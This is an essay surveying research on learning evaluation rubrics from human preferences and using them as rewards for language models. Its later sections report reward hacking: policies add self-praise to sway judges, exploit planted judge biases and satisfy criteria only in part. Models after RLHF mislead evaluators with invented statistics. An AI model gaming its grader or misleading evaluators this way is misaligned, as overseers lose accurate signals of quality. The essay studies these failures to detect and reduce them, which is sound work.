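Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they made a choice, they answer by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like it. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people,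 who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

For ratings of intelligence, participants' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, participants' estimates correlated at −0.31. The two groups gave similar answers on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be.

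This is a problem for checks on extracted criteria. A language model that reads two answers and explains why people preferred one is in the outsider's position. If its explanation matches the annotator's, both may reflect common beliefs about what makes an answer good, and the choice may have depended on something neither explanation mentions.

The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics also objected to the statistical tests in the job-applicant experiment, and a reanalysis found signs that participants did have access to their reasons. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*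 treats their position as the opposite pole of the debate.

### Weights inferred from decisions

Researchers can also infer a person's criteria from decisions instead of relying on the person's reports. In *policy capturing*, they record many of one person's decisions and the information the person had for each, then fit a regression whose weights represent how the person used that information. Lewis Goldberg did this in 1970 with clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The resulting formulas were on average slightly more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they imitated, probably because a formula applies its weights the same way every time.

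Such formulas can succeed without having the right weights. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that formulas with equal weights, or even random weights of the correct sign, often predict well too. When the qualities tend to rise and fall together, very different weights give nearly the same ranking. This is a milder form of the problem with the ten pairs.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) combined weights inferred from participants' choices with participants' own reports. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers varied the attributes from one choice to the next so that different weights would lead to different choices. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered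 to them.

The weights participants reported correlated with the inferred weights at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The team had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy estimated the weights less well than the participant did, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, participants' advantage over observers is evidence of self-knowledge, although participants may have drawn on memories or beliefs about themselves that observers lacked.

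Morris and colleagues also think studies from the 1970s and 1980s underrated people by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only about 40% of their own participants did. Others took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, and a standard regression can misdescribe someone who does that.

The stockings and homes studies contradict each other less than they seem to. In the homes study, a table named every attribute, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody labels the qualities of a chatbot's answer. Annotators can probably report that an answer broke a word limit, but they may not notice that they favour whichever answer they read last.

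One annotator's weights are also hard to infer from a small number of choices. In the team's simulations, measuring a participant's weights and method accurately took many choices, so every participant made 100. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users who had cast 12 and nine votes, on answers whose qualities nobody had deliberately varied.

### Preferences that the question helps create

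People may not always have a settled preference to recover. Paul Slovic and others hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a long shot with a bigger prize, but then set a higher selling price on the long shot. They paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. An annotator might likewise apply different criteria when rating answers from 1 to 5 than when comparing them in pairs.

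*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for an MIT course on psychology and economics, discusses a related idea called coherent arbitrariness, from a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely and colleagues. An irrelevant number can shift how much people will pay for an unfamiliar item, and they then price similar items consistently with that first figure. Extracted weights could therefore fit a person's choices well and still partly reflect an arbitrary starting point.

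Readers' preferences can depend on information outside the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) offered readers three versions of a research abstract, one written by a human, one written by a language model, and one edited by a language model. When readers knew which was which, 55% chose the edited version, but they had no significant preference when they had to guess. A rubric extracted from the informed readers' choices might reward the edited abstracts for clarity, even though readers without the authorship labels did not favour them.

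One reply, which the economist Charles Plott developed in the 1990s, is that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, so the oddities are strongest in unfamiliar tasks. Morris and colleagues provide some support for this. Their models assume that each participant kept the same weights for all 100 choices, and they found no strong departure from that when they checked. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw fits Slovic's view better, but their participants were new to the task, so it may fit Plott's view too. Whichever view is right, a rubric describes choices that people made under particular conditions, and it should be tested again when those conditions change.

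### Changing one quality at a time

To find out whether a quality affects a choice, researchers can change it and see what happens. For a reward model $R$, the average effect of a quality is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the quality. Comparing ordinary answers that have the quality with ordinary answers that lack it can give a very different figure, because those answers differ in other ways as well.

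Nobody can write the two versions perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of this kind intractable for text and uses a language model to approximate them. The approximations can mislead, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers tested whether a reward model's score depends on a film review starting with a vowel, which it shouldn't, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

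Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that started with a vowel, and this version, also free of typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. The method works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and these simply add to the score. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since lengthening an answer adds material and shortening it removes it. With this correction, the effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller than ordinary comparisons suggested, and Reber and colleagues think the apparent bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact.

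*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the winning answer to remove surface qualities, such as formatting, wordiness or tone, while keeping its content, and measures how often a reward model then reverses its preference. It assigns a sensitivity of zero where no valid rewrite exists, so an untested pair gets the same score as a stable one.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that statements that predict a reward model's choice often fail to explain it. They trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences in short statements, then tested each statement with two edits. Adding the stated quality to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. For one reward model, the best explanations predicted its preference 92% of the time, but only 48% of them passed both tests. If edits moved scores at random,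 25% would pass. GPT-4o's explanations, without this training, predicted the preference 75% of the time, and 36% passed both tests.

Clumsy rewrites by the editor probably caused some of the failures, since they can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the stated quality. He and colleagues also compare each rewrite with the original, so their results include the side effects that double rewriting is meant to cancel. Still, prediction can clearly succeed 92% of the time even when many explanations name the wrong cause.

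These experiments concern reward models, and people may respond differently to the same edits. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to produce answers that were longer or had more list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per quality. Across all five qualities, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models agreed with people fairly well about lists, but disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. LLM judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

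The qualities had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so a rubric extracted from the reward model could list criteria that people don't apply, or apply in reverse. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The correlation between jargon and human preference was lower on the edited pairs, perhaps because jargon in unedited answers often comes with expertise. The two sets of judgments also came from different people on different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

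Some of the edits changed more than the intended quality. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol, so anyone who rejects it may be rejecting the jargon rather than the length. Bharadwaj and colleagues also chose their five qualities in advance rather than taking them from an extracted rubric. Testing a criterion such as "prefer messages that offer practical help" would mean adding the offer of coffee to the breezy message, removing it from the sympathetic one, and asking new readers to choose.

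## Do rubrics learned from preferences improve training?

To train a language model on a rubric, a developer has an LLM judge check each new answer against the criteria. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Auto-Rubric and ARGO each search for one rubric to cover a whole domain. Training methods more often generate a new rubric for each prompt, because what makes an answer good can depend on the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because a rapid correction is risky. A general criterion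 such as "contains correct information" leaves the judge to work this out, while the rubric for this question includes both the formula and the safe dose.

Even a specific rubric can reward a bad answer. One version of the method gives 1.0 point for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, so the seven criteria in this rubric total 5.3 points. An answer that applied the formula correctly, used the patient's figures and then recommended giving all 780 mEq at once would meet one essential and one important criterion, earning 1.7 points, or 32% of the full reward.

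### Rubrics written without any choices

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses no preference data, which makes it a useful baseline for methods that do. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics with GRPO, the algorithm behind Think-RM, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the better of two versions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the weights. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, but the fixed list also weighted every criterion equally.

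The team then trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows the score after training:

| Training reward | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade from the judge | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Grade based on a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and the two together did best. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, so o3-mini's rubrics could match them if it had a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial when a model writes the rubric.

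Some of the gain may be specific to the judge, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the models on HealthBench. The relative improvement compared with overall grades was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

Removing the pitfall criteria from the rubrics did not change the HealthBench score. The team suspects that a language model can't easily predict another model's mistakes.

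### Contrasting the preferred and rejected answers

No reference answer exists for a message to a friend who has lost his job, but people can still say which of two messages they prefer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, a project first released in October 2025, turn such pairs into rubrics in three steps:

1. Contrast: a language model reads a prompt and its answers, knowing which one won, and writes criteria that explain the difference. *Hard rules* are requirements stated in the prompt, such as a limit of one paragraph. *Principles* are qualities the prompt leaves unstated, such as a consistent tone.
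2. Filter: the same model judges the pair again with the rubric in front of it. If its verdict doesn't match the label, the team discards the rubric.
3. Train: one copy of Qwen3-8B learns to write these rubrics from the prompt alone, before any answers exist, and another learns to judge with them. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

The filter is as lenient as Auto-Rubric's check. A rubric that the judge ignores still passes if the judge would have picked the winner without it.

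Many of the labels that the paper calls human did not come from people. GPT-4's scores determined the winners in UltraFeedback, two reward models ranked the answers to medical and science questions, and automatic checks labelled another set. This may explain why Rubric-RM did less well at predicting people's preferences. It beat the best earlier judge of similar size by an average of 8.4 points over ten tests, but by only 1.8 points (67.0% against 65.2%) on HelpSteer3, where people supplied the labels.

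Tianci Liu and colleagues also used Rubric-RM to choose between answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on other rewards. IFEval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, and the other two tests cover general requests.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Arena-Hard, style-corrected | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
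|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

Rubric-RM's clearest advantage over ordinary reward models is in training a policy to follow explicit instructions, where ArmoRM and Skywork made the policy slightly worse. This makes sense, because Rubric-RM's hard rules restate those instructions. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with Rubric-RM tied with the one trained on Skywork's single score after correcting for length.

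RLCF is the closest comparison for the value of preferences, because its checklists come from the instruction rather than from recorded choices. Rubric-RM led it by only 0.9 points on IFEval but by more than four on each of the general tests. One would expect this if choices mainly reveal standards that aren't in the prompt. However, the team took most of the other models' scores from an earlier paper, so the training data may also have differed. On InfoBench, the RLCF model scored 84.1 in that paper but 81.5 when the team reran it. Rubric-RM scored 83.0.

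In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a rubric in one step produces long, repetitive lists. Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data have at least seven criteria. When they removed a few criteria at random and retrained a judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. The criteria may well have been redundant, but the result would be the same if the judge made little use of its rubric.

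In CDRRM, a large language model first profiles each of two answers on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and must support each finding with passages from the prompt and the answer. It then compares the profiles and writes a short rubric. When the judge was Qwen3-8B, without further training, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% with no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. Most of the improvement over one-step rubrics came on RM-Bench, which includes stylish but worse answers.

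The generator needed only 3,000 training examples and did nearly as well with 1,000. But a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the rubrics in those examples, so the method takes more resources than the small number of examples suggests.

CDRRM's rubric generator takes both answers as input, unlike the one in OpenRubrics. In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company, and the worse answer used headings and broke off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric required a summary that was not cut off and had no unrequested headings or bullet points. These rules fit the pair so closely that they nearly state which answer is better. They help a judge compare those two answers, but they may be less useful as a reward for the many different answers a policy writes during training. Dengcan Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on CDRRM's rubrics.

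### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter judges on preference pairs, then gave each judge rubrics written by the model it was built on. Averaged over four tests, the rubrics lowered the Tulu3 judge's accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% but raised the Qwen3 judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

To find out why, they took 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench and had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each one:

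| Rubric | Tulu3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the right answer from the wrong one, so the highly rated rubrics were likely to help. The drop with poor rubrics is more informative, because it shows that bad criteria lead a judge to make mistakes it would not have made without them.

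C2, short for "cooperative yet critical", uses this effect to make training data. For each pair, it measures how strongly the judge favours the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ when it reads rubric $r$:

$$m(r) = \log p(y_w \mid r) - \log p(y_l \mid r)$$

The same calculation without a rubric gives a baseline, $m_\emptyset$. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 75% has a margin of 1.10 and is helpful, while one that lowers it to 40% has a margin of −0.41 and is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because it reduces the margin but the judge still favors the preferred answer. Comparing each rubric with this baseline fixes the main weakness of the OpenRubrics filter.

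The base model generates 16 rubrics for each pair of answers, and C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. It uses these to train a rubric generator with DPO to produce helpful ones. It trains the judge with GRPO to predict the preferred answer and to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading. If the judge later classifies a rubric as misleading, C2 discards it and has the judge compare the answers without a rubric.

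With Qwen3-8B, C2 reached an average accuracy of 78.5%, about the same as the 78.4% that the earlier Qwen3 judge reached with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. C2 was ahead on RM-Bench (87.8% against 84.6%) but behind on RewardBench 2 (71.0% against 73.9%). With Tulu3, C2 scored only 58.3%, compared with 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics.

Leaving the misleading rubrics out of training lowered average accuracy on three of the tests from 83.5% to 80.7% with Qwen3 and from 64.5% to 60.9% with Tulu3. C2 needs about two and a half times as many tokens as an ordinary reasoning judge, but it still scored about two points higher when that judge used the extra tokens for majority voting.

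Kawabata and Sugawara then used C2 to choose training pairs for policies. The resulting Tulu3 policy had a length-corrected win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the reasoning judge and 12.8% before training. For Qwen3, the corresponding figures were 40.9%, 38.2% and 37.4%. GPT-4 had labelled the preference pairs and GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the results don't establish whether people would also prefer the policies trained with C2.

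### Adding criteria while the policy changes

A rubric written before training can't cover habits that the policy develops later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that policies started adding self-praise to their answers, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which persuaded judges that the advice was relevant.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria during training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a rubric written by people. At each step, the current policy and an older one (either the reference policy from before training or the policy from the previous step) each generate eight answers to the same prompt. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates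 leaves about eight new criteria for the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers with the longer rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds that the resulting solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks. Comparing them could produce a criterion that rewards the first addition or penalises the second.

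The paper gives a mathematical reason to add criteria. Let $g_U$ be the training update under the complete set of true criteria, $g_R$ the update under the written rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria missing from it. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_I\|_1$$

Adding half of the missing criteria, by weight, would halve this bound on the error. But the argument assumes that each new criterion is true and correctly weighted. If o3-mini adds a standard that people don't hold, the update has a new error that the formula doesn't include.

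The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after training on human-written rubrics alone, and after training with OnlineRubrics, in the version that compares answers with the previous step's policy:

| Test | Who or what judges | Before | Human-written rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | language model | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | language model | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
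| Arena-Hard | language model | 50.0% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| Expert questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using experts' rubrics | 33.6% | 39.2% | 41.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | answer key | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | answer key | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.5% |

Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics, with the largest gain in the first row. People took no part in that comparison, but they wrote the original rubrics, including those for the expert questions, and graded some answers so that the team could choose a reliable automatic grader. o3-mini made all the comparisons that produced new criteria, without any human preference labels. The gains are two points or less on tests with answer keys, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste.

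Length accounts for much of the rest. Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain vanished after correcting for length. OnlineRubrics had a higher length-corrected win rate of 30.4%, or 31.5% in the version that uses the reference policy. But adding one fixed list of general requirements to every human-written rubric gave 30.3%, so criteria tailored to each prompt added about a point at most on this measure.

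### From text to images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) extends Auto-Rubric's approach to making and editing images. A vision-language model gets two images for the same prompt and a label showing which was preferred, then writes criteria to explain the choice. It checks and revises them as Auto-Rubric does. The paper describes its rubrics as specific to each prompt, but its experiments use one stored rubric for each task, made by merging the criteria.

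With the rubrics, three vision-language judges agreed with human choices between images more often, by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 76.6% to 78.3% on HPDv3, a large collection of comparisons between generated images. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the images. Without rubrics, swapping the order shifted their preferences by 30 to 35 points. Rubrics guided by human examples cut this to about 9 or 10, while rubrics written without examples left it at 28 to 32, so the human examples gave the judges information they didn't already have.

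The method trains an image generator by having it make two pictures for each prompt. The judge picks one, which gets a fixed reward, and the other gets a fixed penalty. With Gemini as the judge, this raised the FLUX.1-dev model's score from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, an automatic check of whether images contain what the prompt asked for. Image editing improved less, from 7.54 to 7.85 on one test and from 4.35 to 4.43 on another. The main results don't include FLUX trained on Gemini's choices without a rubric, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the rubric and how much from using a strong judge.

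### Can a policy game a written rubric?

*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises a policy's reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. *CDRRM* presents explicit criteria as a remedy for the opacity that makes ordinary reward models vulnerable to it, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* says its rubrics and fixed judge reduce it. Neither paper's main experiments measure reward hacking. OpenRubrics and C2 are also weak tests of whether rubrics reduce it, because their policies learned by DPO from a fixed set of answers and could not repeatedly generate new answers and adjust to the judge's scores.

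Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave policies that opportunity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Other researchers had generated the rubrics automatically, without learning them from people's choices. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* had also used, and the other was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

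With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. At the first check, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. For science, the share they rejected rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, showed the same difference between the judges. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

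The most common error, in about a third of cases, was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. For example, a judge might accept an answer that names a drug but not its dose. Judges also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without stating the specific fact. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, with nearly the same mix of error types. Written criteria make such errors easier to diagnose than a single reward score, which would not show which requirement the policy had learned to fake.

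Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. When it stops shrinking, further training has probably stopped helping. Across the four main runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Because the measure uses the rubric as its standard, developers can't use it to tell whether the rubric is wrong.

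A stronger judge did not solve that second problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, a panel of models compared the policy's answers before and after training. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete (by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale) but less accurate (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91).

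The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Answers got longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The judges without a rubric still rated five named qualities, including conciseness, which could have made them harsher on long answers but doesn't explain the lower ratings for accuracy.

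It is unknown whether rubrics learned from preferences would have done better. In principle they could, because rejected answers show what people dislike, and a rubric can include rules against those things, such as CDRRM's rule against headings. But if a language model can explain every choice by something the preferred answer included, the rubric will have the same imbalance.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness in a judge to study how a policy discovers it. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and tracked the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised a small model's score from 42.8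 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Policies began exploiting a judge's bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On a set of instruction-following prompts, they began exploiting favoured words around step 116 and self-praise around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. Biases toward features that usually accompany quality, such as detail or headings, may therefore be the hardest to catch in time.

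Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a general tendency to please its grader, which is broader than any individual trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) measures this tendency by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit by changing it before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric's wording but ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Within a step, it scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. If two criteria are near-duplicates, dropping each with a probability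 of 50% removes both only 25% of the time, so a second version of the method drops similar criteria together.

Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on science questions. Without dropout, its score from a stronger judge on new questions peaked at 67.5%, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. Its score from the judge used in training kept rising, as in the scaling study of generative reward models. With dropout of half the criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. On medical questions, dropout raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, but the peaks were almost equal. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout.

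## Where does elicitation fall short on complex tasks?

Two comforting messages take a minute to read, and most annotators can take in everything that matters about them. Two 20-page reports or two long programs are harder to judge, and people's choices between them may leave out the criteria a developer most needs. This can happen in four ways. Suppose annotators compare pairs of AI-written sales forecasts for a shop:

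| Obstacle | Example | What more choices from the same annotators add |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators don't see the flaw | A formula counts December twice, and nobody checks it | The same mistake again |
| The standard never varies | No forecast gives a range of likely outcomes | Nothing |
| The standard belongs to a specialist | A forecast breaks a tax rule that only accountants know | Nothing, unless an accountant joins |
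| The standard depends on a local detail | One price is wrong on page 9 of the better forecast | A label that still doesn't mention the price |

An annotator with more time could find the double-counted December, but more time wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the tax rule recognize the tax error.

### Flaws that annotators miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers. In one task, 35 online freelancers read a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and a language model's argument for one of two answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests. The study compared the participants' judgments of each model before and after RLHF.

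| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

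People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A method that learned criteria from this judgment might well extract the criterion "support the answer with statistics". The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

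In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these changes. They found in the code that the question-answering model had trained on stories cut to a few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the stories. With little chance of learning to answer correctly, the model learned to give answers that sounded correct. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues reran, a newer model with the full stories improved from 49% to 72% correct and did not game its reward model. They did not repeat the human study.

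Their objection is strong, and it makes the study poor evidence of what RLHF normally does to a model. It matters less for elicitation, because people already accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the faulty programs before RLHF. Those rates may be higher than usual, since Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On the other hand, these evaluators earned bonuses for accuracy and had several minutes per item, while voters on public sites may spend about one minute.

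Omissions seem to be especially hard to notice. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed an AI system's analysis of the kind of data they work with. Most missed that it had ignored seasonality when looking for peak sales, although seasonality is basic knowledge in marketing. Nobody named the variables that the system should have included in its model but left out. Quality checks do not remove all such errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) re-examined 100 human annotations of machine-learning papers. The annotations had already passed a check, but 26% were wrong, often because the annotators had overlooked a fine detail.

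### Standards that never vary

Movva and colleagues' method can show that a quality never differs between the answers in a dataset, but only if the quality appears in some of them. If no forecast includes a range of outcomes, the method will find no feature for ranges, and nothing in the choices or answers will indicate that one is missing.

Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAgent*, look for such criteria outside the data, in advice that experts have published on the web. This is a reply to the idea that enough choices will eventually reveal every standard. Their example is a request to draft an academic talk on coffee and research productivity. EvalAgent handles it in four steps, with GPT-4o-mini doing the reading and writing:

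1. It turns the request into general search queries, such as what the key components of an academic talk are. Searching for the request itself would mostly find pages about coffee.
2. It scores the pages for expertise and relevance, and keeps the best five for each query.
3. It answers each query from those pages and condenses the answers into a list of advice.
4. It merges the lists, rewrites the advice as criteria for this particular talk, and ranks them by relevance.

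The resulting criteria include a compelling opening and a focus on big-picture questions, neither of which the user mentioned. Wadhwa and colleagues had people rate criteria for writing tasks, drawn from several sources, on obviousness (0 to 1) and usefulness for judging an answer (1 to 3). The last column gives the share of criteria that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts met, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

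| Source of criteria | Average number | Obviousness | Usefulness | Met by first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the request into its parts | 6 | 0.96 | 2.94 | 77% |
| Prompting a language model | 30 | 0.78 | 2.67 | 62% |
| Web advice | 22 | 0.58 | 2.46 | 51% |
| People | 9 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 73% |

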